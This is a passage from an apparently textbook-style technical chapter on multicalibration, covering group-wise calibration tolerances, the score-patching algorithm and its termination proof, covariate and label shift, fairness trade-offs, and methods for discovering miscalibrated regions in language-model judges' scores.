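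Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, since a group's mean residual is an average of its mean residuals at each score level. It also implies ordinary calibration if the listed groups divide up all the cases, as code and essays do here. Otherwise, developers can ensure ordinary calibration by adding a group that contains every case.

### Why small groups get more tolerance

A fixed tolerance works badly when groups differ greatly in size. Let $\mu(g)$ be the share of all cases that belong to group $g$, $\mu(v,g)$ the share that belong to it and have score $v$, and $u(v,g)$ the outcome rate among the latter. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, counts scores as approximately multicalibrated if every listed group satisfies

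$$\sum_v \frac{\mu(v,g)}{\mu(g)}\,\big(v-u(v,g)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)} .$$

The left side is the average squared gap between score and outcome rate inside the group. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) uses essentially the same definition for a language model's confidence in its answers. Multiplying both sides by $\mu(g)$ gives a simpler form:

$$\sum_v \mu(v,g)\,\big(v-u(v,g)\big)^2 \le \alpha .$$

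Each term is a squared gap weighted by the share of cases it affects. The terms for each group can sum to at most $\alpha$, whatever the group's size, so a small group can have larger gaps.

The tolerance is looser for smaller groups because their observed outcome rates are noisier. With $n$ labelled cases, a group's observed rate has a variance of at most $1/(4n\mu(g))$, so the squared error due to chance grows as the group shrinks, in the same proportion as the tolerance. If an evaluator has 1,000 labels, the standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points for a group of 500 but can be 16 points for a group of 10. The evaluator therefore couldn't verify that the smaller group meets a tolerance strict enough for the larger one.

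The looser tolerance also means weaker protection. Because $\alpha$ limits a squared error, a small value can still allow large gaps. If all scores in a group are equal and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the gap can be up to 0.14 for a group with half the cases and 0.32 for a group with a tenth of them. A group with 1% of the cases has no protection, because its gap can be as large as 1.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead keep the same $\alpha$ for every group but cover only groups that contain at least a share $\gamma$ of the cases. In their bound, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding many groups requires few extra labels. But it also grows as $\gamma^{-3/2}$, so covering groups a tenth as large takes about 32 times as many labels.

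### Patching the scores

The algorithm corrects existing scores and doesn't need access to the model that produced them. In Roth's version, it works as follows:

1. For every listed group and score level, compute the outcome rate and the weighted squared gap.
2. If no group's weighted squared gaps add up to more than $\alpha$, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the group and score level with the largest weighted squared gap, move those scores to the observed outcome rate, and go back to step 1.

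Each change in step 3 is called a patch. Unlike the recalibration methods described earlier, a patch depends on the group as well as the score, so it can give different new scores to two cases that started with the same score.

In the original example of masked miscalibration, a judge scores 500 code comparisons and 500 essay comparisons at 0.7, while the outcome rates are 0.9 for code and 0.5 for essays. Each group has a gap of 0.2 and contains half the cases, so its weighted squared gap is $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, both groups exceed it, and the algorithm can start with either one.

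| Stage | Code score | Essay score | Average bias | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Code patched | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Essays patched | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Each patch lowers the Brier score by 0.02, and the final score of 0.17 is the minimum calculated earlier for this example. After the first patch, though, the average bias and expected calibration error (ECE) are worse than at the start because the code errors no longer cancel the essay errors, so a developer who watched only those two measures would undo the patch.

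In the example with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, each row of the table has a weighted squared gap of 0.01, and each subject's gaps add up to 0.02. With $\alpha$ just below 0.01, four patches correct all the scores. An algorithm that checked only group averages would leave the scores unchanged.

### Why the patching stops

It isn't obvious that this process ever ends, because each patch changes the score levels that the next round has to check. The proof relies on the Brier score. Suppose a patch moves the cases in group $g$ from score $v$ to their outcome rate $u$. Their mean squared residual was $(v-u)^2 + u(1-u)$, and after the patch it is $u(1-u)$. All other scores stay the same, so the overall Brier score falls by exactly

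$$\mu(v,g)\,(v-u)^2 ,$$

which is the weighted squared gap. The Brier score starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so the total of all these reductions is at most 1.

We also need a minimum size for each patch to limit how many there can be. If the algorithm hasn't stopped, some group's weighted squared gaps add up to more than $\alpha$. With $k$ score levels, at least one of those weighted squared gaps must exceed $\alpha/k$. If $k$ stayed fixed, there could be at most $k/\alpha$ patches.

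But a patch can create a new score level, so $k$ can grow by one each round and the guaranteed progress shrinks. The process still ends, because the sum $\alpha/k + \alpha/(k+1) + \dots$ eventually passes any limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the bound becomes roughly $k\,e^{1/\alpha}$ patches, which is more than $10^{43}$ when $\alpha$ is 0.01.

Roth solves this by rounding every score, at the start and after each patch, to the nearest multiple of $\alpha$, where $1/\alpha$ is a whole number. There are then never more than $1/\alpha + 1$ levels. Rounding moves a score by at most $\alpha/2$, which costs at most $\alpha^2/4$ in squared error, so each patch lowers the Brier score by at least

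$$\frac{\alpha}{1/\alpha+1} - \frac{\alpha^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^2}{4} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4} .$$

The algorithm therefore stops after at most $4/\alpha^2$ patches. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the bound is 40,000, although the example above needed only two. The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups, but having more groups makes each round slower.

The same argument shows that multicalibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. Only the initial rounding can raise the Brier score, and by at most $\alpha + \alpha^2/4$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar result for their own definition. Any set of scores has a multicalibrated version whose mean squared error against the true probabilities is higher by less than $6\alpha$. If multicalibrating changes the scores substantially, the new scores are more accurate.

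These proofs assume the algorithm has access to the true outcome rates. With limited labels, an algorithm that always picks the largest observed gap will tend to pick gaps that chance has exaggerated. Using fresh labels for every patch would avoid this but require many more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse the same labels and apply a method from differential privacy that limits how much any single label can affect the results.

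### When groups overlap

Code and essays don't overlap, so patching one didn't change the other's scores. When groups overlap, a patch for one can worsen another's calibration. Suppose a judge scores every comparison at 0.5, and the list has two groups, code and "longer answer first". The four columns below have 250 comparisons each, and $\alpha$ is 0.005.

| | Code, longer first | Code, shorter first | Essay, longer first | Essay, shorter first | Brier score |
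|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Scores at start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After patch 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| After patch 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| After patch 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

At the start, the scores are right for "longer answer first" but too low for code, where the outcome rate is 0.7. The first patch raises all the code scores to 0.7. That makes them too high for code comparisons with the longer answer first, so the second patch moves those back to 0.5. The remaining code scores, still at 0.7, are now too low, so the third patch raises them to 0.9. Every patch lowers the Brier score, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier set of scores.

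The algorithm ends with the right score for code comparisons with the shorter answer first, although nobody listed that combination as a group. But essays with the shorter answer first belong to neither listed group, so their scores stay at 0.5 although their outcome rate is 0.1. The average bias has also gone from zero to −0.1, because the errors for code no longer offset those for essays. Adding the group of all cases fixes both problems. Without rounding, this takes three more patches, which lower the Brier score to 0.17.

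### Searching instead of listing

Checking each group on a list becomes impractical when there are many groups. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to replace the list with a learning algorithm that searches for groups with large errors.

The learner takes the cases at one score level and tries to predict their residuals from their features. Let $c(x)$ be 1 for cases in a group and 0 for all others. Over the cases with score $v$,

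$$\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y-v) \mid s=v\,] = P(g \mid s=v)\;\mathbb{E}[\,y-v \mid g,\ s=v\,] .$$

If a group is reasonably large and its mean residual is far from zero, then membership in the group is correlated with the residuals, and a learner that looks for correlation can detect it. In the example where every score is 0.7, each residual is either +0.3 or −0.7, but a regression on subject gives an average of +0.2 for code and −0.2 for essays.

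The learner doesn't have to find the exact group. It only has to be what theorists call a weak agnostic learner: if some group in the class has a correlation above a threshold, the learner returns a function $h(x)$, with values between −1 and 1, whose own correlation with the residuals is at least some smaller number $\tau$. The algorithm then adds a small multiple $\eta\,h(x)$ to the scores at that level. Setting $h$ to zero at all other levels and measuring correlation over all cases, the Brier score falls by

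$$2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\,h(x)(y-s)\,] - \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\,h(x)^2\,] \;\ge\; 2\eta\tau - \eta^2 .$$

With $\eta = \tau$ this is at least $\tau^2$, so there can be at most $1/\tau^2$ updates. When the learner finds no error to correct at any score level, in either direction, no sufficiently large group in the class has a large error.

The class of groups determines how strong this guarantee is. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a group computationally identifiable if a computation of limited complexity can determine from a case's features whether the case belongs to the group. The computation might be limited to combinations of four attributes, for example, or to small decision trees. A random selection of cases usually doesn't qualify, because the only way to describe it is to list its members.

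This restriction determines which errors count against an algorithm. Suppose an auditor later finds a group of people who repaid their loans more often than a bank's algorithm predicted. Either the algorithm missed something or those people were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the algorithm responsible for every group that it could have identified efficiently from the data it had, and for no others.

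Searching for miscalibrated groups can be computationally hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrating over a class of groups is about as hard as weak agnostic learning for that class, which is difficult in general. For some classes, no fast method exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The learners that developers actually use, such as small decision trees, lack the theoretical guarantee, so a search may find nothing even when a miscalibrated group exists.

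### Unlisted groups and single cases

The multicalibration guarantee covers only groups in the class. Within a listed group, opposite errors can still cancel among predictions with the same score, just as they can across the whole population. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such cancellation within question topics in a system that predicts whether a language model's answers are correct.

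They also give a small example with three equally common cases, two of which form a group. Both cases in the group have a score of 0.2, but the first has a true probability of 1 and the second has a true probability of 0. The group's outcome rate is 0.5, so its gap is 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a group this size can have a gap of up to 0.55, so the algorithm leaves both scores unchanged. If the first case also has its own group, the gap there is 0.8, just above the limit of 0.77 for a group of that size, so the algorithm corrects the score to 1.

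If every case were its own group, this approach would produce the true probability for each case. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a small sample doesn't contain enough information to determine those probabilities. A multicalibrated score of 0.9 for code can still average over comparisons with true probabilities of 0.8 and 1, so it isn't necessarily right for any particular comparison.

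The guarantee also depends on the recorded outcomes. If human voters unfairly mark down answers written in a certain dialect, a multicalibrated judge will predict their votes accurately and reproduce the unfairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that unfair data is the most important problem their method doesn't address.

### Estimating a rate in a new population

Multicalibration also helps when the mix of cases changes. Evaluators often want to estimate prevalence, the share of a population with a certain outcome, without labelling every case. Examples include how often people would prefer a new model's answers and what share of posts break a rule.

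The Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier does this by adjusting a judge's pass rate for its sensitivity and specificity, which it assumes are the same in the new population. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption fails under covariate shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of features that leaves the probability of the outcome given the features unchanged.

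The code and essay example shows how badly the correction can fail. After patching, the scores are 0.9 for code and 0.5 for essays. If a judge passes every comparison scored above 0.6, it passes all the code comparisons and rejects all the essay comparisons. When the subjects are equally common, its sensitivity is $450/700$, or 64%, and its specificity is $250/300$, or 83%. Now suppose essays grow to 80% of the comparisons, with the same preferences within each subject.

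| Share of essays | True rate | Average if every score is 0.7 | Corrected pass rate | Average multicalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% | 70% | 7% | 58% |

All three methods are exactly right for the original mix, but only the multicalibrated scores are right for the new one. The corrected pass rate is off by 51 points because the judge's sensitivity has fallen to 31% and its specificity has risen to 95%. Both rates are averages over code and essays, so they change with the mix.

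Roth proves a general version of the result. For each set of features $x$, let $w(x)$ be how common it is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. In the example, $w$ is 0.4 for code and 1.6 for essays. If the outcome rate given the features hasn't changed, averages in the new population are weighted averages in the old one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,y-s\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)(y-s)\,] = \sum_v P_{\text{old}}(s=v)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)(y-v) \mid s=v\,] .$$

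Suppose the scores are multicalibrated with respect to $w$, meaning that the absolute values of the terms on the right add up to at most $\alpha$. Then the average score in the new population is within $\alpha$ of the true prevalence. This guarantee requires no labels from the new population.

Multiaccuracy with respect to $w$ would be enough to estimate prevalence alone, because the proof only requires the total to be small. Multicalibration also keeps the scores calibrated overall in the new population, with a total error of at most $\alpha$. Roth shows that one can then estimate the loss of any decision rule based on the scores, again without new labels.

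The result requires the listed groups to capture the shift. If only the balance between code and essays changes, those two groups are enough. But suppose half the essays are cover letters, where people prefer the first answer 30% of the time, and half are school essays, where they prefer it 70% of the time. A score of 0.5 is calibrated for essays as a whole, but it is 0.2 too high if all the essays in the new population are cover letters. When the groups capture $w$ only approximately, Roth's bound on the error grows by the average distance between $w$ and its closest approximation.

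Linder and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. As the shift grew, standard methods became more biased, while the bias of a multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero. A simulation can hold outcome rates given the features fixed, but in real data they may change, so the two applications are a harder test. One estimated employment rates across US states from census survey data, and the other used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both. Linder and colleagues caution that the labelled data should cover the main features on which the populations may differ.

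### When the outcome rates change

Multicalibration on old data doesn't help if outcomes become more or less likely for cases with the same features. If people's taste in code changes and they now prefer the first answer in 80% of the cases scored 0.9, that score is 0.1 too high, even if it was carefully multicalibrated on old votes.

Under a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with a given outcome have the same mix of features as before. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works because sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but multicalibrated scores are no longer calibrated. Suppose a judge's scores are calibrated for a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, and a developer then uses the judge on a model that answers 70% correctly. Suppose also that correct answers from the two models look alike, and so do incorrect ones. The odds of a correct answer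 have fallen from 19 to about 2.3, so the odds implied by every score should fall by the same factor. An answer with a score of 0.9 now has about a 52% chance of being correct.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports this kind of failure in group-fairness experiments. When the base rates changed after training, the difference in bias between groups grew for every method tested. A score calibrated to the old base rate is off by the change in the base rate's log-odds, so the errors differ between groups if that change does.

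An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of change is more plausible. If users start asking for more essays, a covariate shift is a reasonable assumption. If a different model writes the answers, neither assumption is safe, since the same judge had very different error rates for two models in Fiedler's experiment. The only direct way to check is to label a small sample from the new population.

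### Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

Some people judge fairness by whether a system's errors are equally common in every group. For scores, this means that the average score for cases with outcome 1 should be the same in every group, and likewise for cases with outcome 0. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this balance. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that calibrated scores can't satisfy balance when groups have different base rates, unless prediction is perfect.

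The conflict follows from a short calculation. In a group with base rate $b$, let $m_1$ be the average score of cases with outcome 1 and $m_0$ the average score of cases with outcome 0. If the scores are calibrated in the group, the average score equals the base rate:

$$b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_0 = b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m_0}{1-m_1} = \frac{b}{1-b} .$$

If two groups have the same $m_1$ and $m_0$, the left side of the second equation is the same for both, so they must have the same base rate. The only exception is $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$, where every prediction is certain and correct. The calculation uses only the average score in each group, so even multiaccuracy is enough to cause the conflict.

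In the code and essay example, the scores satisfy balance before patching because every score is 0.7, whatever the subject or outcome. Patching corrects the scores but makes them unbalanced, because among cases where people rejected the first answer, those about code now score 0.9 and those about essays score 0.5.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example with weather forecasts. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20% on each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the mayor of A complains that on sunny days, her city's forecasts gave a much higher chance of rain than B's. Her complaint groups days by whether it rained, which nobody could have known in advance. "Sunny days" is therefore not a group in the sense used here, just as "correct answers" was not a group for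 AI judges.

Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of the people a tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool misses 30% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends, the tool must wrongly flag 17.5% of the people in it who don't. If a fifth of the second group reoffends, the tool must wrongly flag 4.4% of those who don't. People who wouldn't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

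The conflict also limits what evaluators can expect from a judge. If an imperfect judge's scores are calibrated for each of two models with different accuracy, the average score will differ between the models for correct answers, incorrect answers or both. Such a difference doesn't by itself show that the judge is biased.

Which standard matters more depends on the purpose. Tay–Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a genetics company shouldn't lower its risk estimates for them just to equalise false alarms. But they accept that a lender may have good reason to depart from accurate predictions. If one group has lower salaries because of past discrimination, calibrated scores will correctly predict that its members will repay less often, and some people would want the lender to correct for that.

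## Finding groups that nobody named

Multicalibration protects only the groups that someone has listed or that a search can find. Evaluators often don't know in advance which features matter, so they need to search the data for groups whose scores are miscalibrated. Most existing software for finding a model's weak spots looks for groups with high error or low accuracy, so it can miss masked miscalibration completely.

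### Why high error is the wrong target

Suppose a judge scores every comparison at 0.5, and people prefer the first answer in 70% of the code comparisons and 30% of the essay comparisons. Every residual is +0.5 or −0.5, so every squared residual is 0.25. A search for groups with a high squared error finds none, although the scores are 0.2 too low for code and 0.2 too high for essays.

At other scores, the search can mislead. In a group with score $s$ and outcome rate $p$, the expected squared residual is

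$$(s-p)^2 + p(1-p) = s^2 + (1-2s)\,p .$$

Among cases that share a score above 0.5, the mean squared error falls as the outcome rate rises, so a group whose scores are too low has a lower error than average. In the original example, every score is 0.7, and the outcome rates are 0.9 for code and 0.5 for essays. The mean squared error is 0.13 for code, 0.29 for essays and 0.21 overall. A search for groups with high error might therefore flag the essays but would never flag the code, even though its scores are too low.

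A search for groups with a high mean squared residual would also flag the essays even if every score were correct. With correct scores of 0.9 for code and 0.5 for essays, the mean squared residual is 0.09 for code and 0.25 for essays, because votes on essays are harder to predict. Accuracy is no better as a target, since it depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls and can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.9.

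The mean residual distinguishes wrong scores from votes that are merely hard to predict. If the scores were right, it would be zero for both code and essays, however unpredictable the votes. Instead, it is +0.2 for code and −0.2 for essays. A search for masked miscalibration therefore has to use signed residuals.

### Slice finders

Researchers use the term "slice" for a group found by searching for errors. *Slice Finder*, the program in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), searches for slices where a model performs poorly by growing a decision tree or working through combinations of features. The paper warns that when a program checks many slices, some will look bad by chance.

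Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made the search exhaustive. Their slices are rules such as "gender is female and degree is PhD". Let $\bar L_S$ be the average error in slice $S$, which contains $n_S$ of the $n$ cases, and let $\bar L$ be the average error overall. The program ranks slices by

$$\omega\left(\frac{\bar L_S}{\bar L}-1\right) - (1-\omega)\left(\frac{n}{n_S}-1\right),$$

where $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term rewards high error and the second penalises small slices. The program returns only slices with a positive value. With squared residuals as the error, the essays in the example qualify if $\omega$ is above about 0.72. The code comparisons can't qualify at any weight, because both terms are negative.

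Replacing the errors with signed residuals doesn't solve this. The formula divides by the overall average, which is zero when opposite errors cancel. To save time, the program also assumes that narrowing a slice can't increase its total error. That isn't true of signed residuals, which in the example add up to 0 over all 1,000 comparisons but to +100 over the 500 about code.

SliceLine needs a table of features. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) works on data without one, such as images. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, then clusters the cases using the embedding, the true label and the class the model predicted. In tests on 1,235 settings with known weak slices, it found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. It can also describe a slice in words.

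The clustering in Domino favours slices with a single kind of error, such as all false positives, so it keeps some information about the direction of errors. But it uses predicted classes instead of probabilities, so it can't show whether a score should have been 0.7 or 0.9. It also uses the true label to assign a case to a slice, so nobody can assign a new case until its outcome is known, and the slices are therefore not groups in the sense used here. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a more recent slice finder, also builds its slices around errors.

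### Searching in one direction at a time

Signed searches are older than most slice finders. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, look for a group in which multiplying the odds of every score by the same number $q$ would make the outcomes much more likely. For a group $g$, they compute

$$\max_q\;\Big[\log q \sum_{i\in g} y_i \;-\; \sum_{i\in g}\log(1-s_i+q\,s_i)\Big].$$

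The scores are too low if the best $q$ is above 1 and too high if it is below 1. In the code and essay example, the best $q$ is about 3.9 for code and 0.43 for essays, so this measure detects both errors. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) has the user choose a direction before the search starts, so an evaluator looking for opposite errors would have to run the search twice, once in each direction.

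A group can include any combination of values for each feature, so four features with five values each already define about 920,000 groups. Zhang and Neill avoid checking them all by finding the best set of values for one feature at a time and repeating this until the result stops improving.

They tried the search on records of 6,172 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They first fitted a logistic regression that gave each risk level its own predicted rate. Such a fit makes the residuals sum to zero at every level, so the predictions were perfectly calibrated on these data. Yet the predictions were too low for defendants with more than five prior offences, who were given an average risk of 60% when 72% reoffended, and too high for those with no prior offences, who were given an average risk of 38% when 29% reoffended.

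After adding prior offences to the regression, Zhang and Neill searched again. The new predictions were 10 points too low for men under 25 and 17 points too high for a group of 202 women who were charged with misdemeanours and had risk levels 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The odd list of risk levels suggests that the search may have partly fitted noise.

### A regression tree on the residuals

The simplest usable method is to fit an ordinary regression tree that predicts the residual from every feature known when the system gives its score. The algorithm tries every way of splitting the cases in two by one feature and keeps the split that best separates the residuals. It then splits each part in the same way until the parts reach a minimum size or further splits improve the separation too little. Each final part, or leaf, is a discovered group, and its average residual is the group's estimated error.

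For example, suppose a judge scores 1,000 comparisons at 0.7, with 250 in each row below. The numbers are again invented and exclude sampling noise.

| Subject | Prompt | First answer preferred | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | short | 90% | +0.20 |
| Code | long | 80% | +0.10 |
| Essay | short | 70% | 0.00 |
| Essay | long | 40% | −0.30 |

The residuals average zero and every case has the same score, so average bias and expected calibration error (ECE) are both zero. If a split divides $n$ cases into parts of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ with mean residuals $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_2$, its gain is

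$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n^2}\,(\bar e_1-\bar e_2)^2 .$$

Splitting by subject gives mean errors of +0.15 and −0.15 and a gain of 0.0225. Splitting by prompt length gives +0.10 and −0.10 and a gain of 0.01, so the tree splits by subject first. Within essays, splitting by prompt length gains another 0.0225 and isolates the long essay prompts, which have an error of −0.30. Within code, the same split gains 0.0025, so a tree with a higher minimum gain would leave code as one group.

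The gain is how much more the Brier score of those cases would fall if you added each part's own mean residual to the scores in that part, rather than adding the overall mean residual to all the scores.

The features should include the score itself. Otherwise the tree can't find errors that cancel between score levels, as in the political markets, where prices of 30 cents were too high and prices of 70 cents were too low.

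A tree can still miss a pattern that no single split reveals. Suppose a judge overrates longer answers about code and underrates longer essays, by 0.2 in each case, and half the comparisons in each subject have the longer answer first. Splitting by subject gives two parts with a mean residual of zero, and so does splitting by which answer is longer. Neither split improves the fit, so the tree makes no splits. Growing a separate tree for each subject would find the pattern. Zhang and Neill point out that a tree may also divide a real group among several leaves. In their own tests, when errors were spread thinly over several related combinations of features, their search detected them about 60% of the time, compared with only about 25% for a regression on feature combinations.

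The error the tree finds is a minimum, because errors can still cancel inside a leaf. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that wide score bins have the opposite problem and exaggerate the differences between regions. If a bin runs from 0.5 to 1, outcome rates will differ between regions simply because the scores do. Using residuals avoids this problem because it subtracts each case's own score from its outcome.

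### Learning which cases belong together

A tree depends on features that someone has recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start from the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network once it has read the prompt. Their aim is to estimate the local error at each input $x$:

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y-s \mid x\,].$$

Most inputs appear only once in the data, with a single outcome, so nobody can compute $\delta(x)$ directly. The method averages the residuals of similar cases instead. A small neural network $\phi$ turns each hidden state into a point, and nearby cases count for more:

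$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,e_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}, \qquad K(x,x_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight $K$ is 1 for two cases at the same point and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

The estimate depends on which cases end up close together. If $\phi$ mixes code and essay comparisons, their residuals cancel and the local average is zero everywhere. If it separates them, the averages are +0.2 and −0.2. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train $\phi$ to make the local averages as large as possible in either direction, by maximising

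$$J = \frac1n\sum_i \hat\delta(x_i)^2 .$$

In the code and essay example, $J$ is 0 when the subjects are mixed and 0.04 when they are apart.

This objective has a loophole. If $\phi$ moves every case far from all the others, each local average is just that case's own residual. In the example, those residuals are +0.3 or −0.7, and $J$ rises to 0.21, the Brier score, by fitting pure noise. To close the loophole, training also penalises cases with too few neighbours. The neighbourhood mass $m_i = \sum_j K(x_i,x_j)$ counts the neighbours of case $i$, weighted by closeness, and the full loss is

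$$-J + \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i \max(0,\; m_{\min}-m_i)^2 ,$$

with $m_{\min}=20$. An average over a neighbourhood of mass $m$ has a variance of at most $1/(4m)$, so at a mass of 20 its standard error can still be 0.11. Training computes neighbourhoods within batches of 1,024 cases, but the final estimates draw on up to 20,000, which should make them much steadier. The variance bound holds only for a fixed $\phi$, though, and here training fits $\phi$ to the same residuals that it later averages.

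The bandwidth and the penalty weight $\lambda$ should ideally be set to recover the true local errors as closely as possible, but these errors are unknown in real data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead add the estimated error to each score and pick the settings that give the lowest Brier score on separate validation data. This makes sense because the expected Brier score is lowest when the amount added equals the true local error. On artificial data with known errors, these settings usually did almost as well as the best available, with a median loss in correlation of 0.008, but the loss reached 0.56 in one test where the errors were weakest.

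### Tests with known errors

In the three-cluster test described earlier, scores were too low in one cluster, too high in another and right in the third. The method received only the inputs, scores and outcomes of 10,000 cases. On the test cases, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true local errors. This correlation shows that the method found the pattern, but not that its estimates were the right size, since estimates half as large would have the same correlation.

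In a second test, the errors rose and fell in waves across the inputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared their method, local averaging, with a neural network trained to predict each residual directly. The network worked when the waves were wide, but when they were narrow, its correlation with the true errors was close to zero, even with a larger network and three times as much training. Local averaging still worked well on narrow waves unless the errors were also weak. The comparison didn't include a regression tree.

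### Forty-eight datasets and models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions, where the score is the model's confidence in its chosen answer. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains human preferences between two answers.

In each test set, they picked out one region where the estimated error was below −0.05 and another where it was above +0.05. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE and subtracted the whole test set's error from that of the worse-calibrated region. The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs of datasets and models.

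According to the paper, the worst region in each of these 18 pairs held 41% of the test cases on average, but its detailed results for the same pairs give an average of about 26%, with a range from 0.7% to 48%. Most of these regions were large enough to matter, though the smallest, for Gemma 3 1B on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, held only about eight test cases.

Not all 18 pairs show masked miscalibration. A gap also appears when scores are too high everywhere but more so in one region, and some of the models were too confident on nearly all inputs.

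Qwen3-8B, used as a judge on HH-RLHF, is a clearer example. The model read two answers in random order and gave a probability that the first was better. Its overall reliability diagram showed only moderate miscalibration, but the discovered regions had much larger errors in opposite directions. The dataset's own division into helpfulness and harmlessness did not capture these errors. The worst region held about 36% of the test cases, and its calibration error was 0.135 above the overall figure.

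The paper doesn't say what the comparisons in each region have in common. The hidden state depends on the order of the answers, so $\phi$ may have learned to do what an evaluator does when orienting pairs by length, but this is a guess.

### How far to trust the regions

A method that searches for large averages will find some even in random data. To measure this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took six pairs whose errors had shown moderate or strong variation, shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each pair.

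| Dataset | Model | Real gap | Average gap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ministral 3 14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral 3 3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real gap was always larger, but for the two Qwen models shuffling still produced a gap almost half as large. Noise may not be the only reason. Shuffling also breaks the link between scores and outcomes, which makes high scores too high and low scores too low in the shuffled data. The method can then learn to sort cases by score, and the regions it finds may be miscalibrated in the real test data in a way that an ordinary reliability diagram would show. Shuffling outcomes only among cases with similar scores would better test for errors that such a diagram hides.

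Training runs from different random starting points gave similar error estimates, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98. However, 9% to 21% of cases changed from "too high" to "too low" or the reverse between runs. The regions are therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single case.

Training $\phi$ also seems worthwhile. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged over neighbours in the raw hidden states instead, they mostly found a general tendency for scores to be too high. They found a region worse than the overall figure in 58% of the 48 pairs this way, compared with 80% when they trained $\phi$.

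All 12 models were base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their scores spread over a wider range and because later training can damage calibration. Most AI judges and forecasters are chat or reasoning models, so the sizes of their gaps may differ. The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes. In several model families, the errors varied more between inputs as the models got larger, which suggests that scale alone won't remove the problem.

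### Groups from a model's written reasoning

The regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found have no names, and on MMLU-Pro they cut across the subject categories. Fedorova and colleagues instead get readable groups from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

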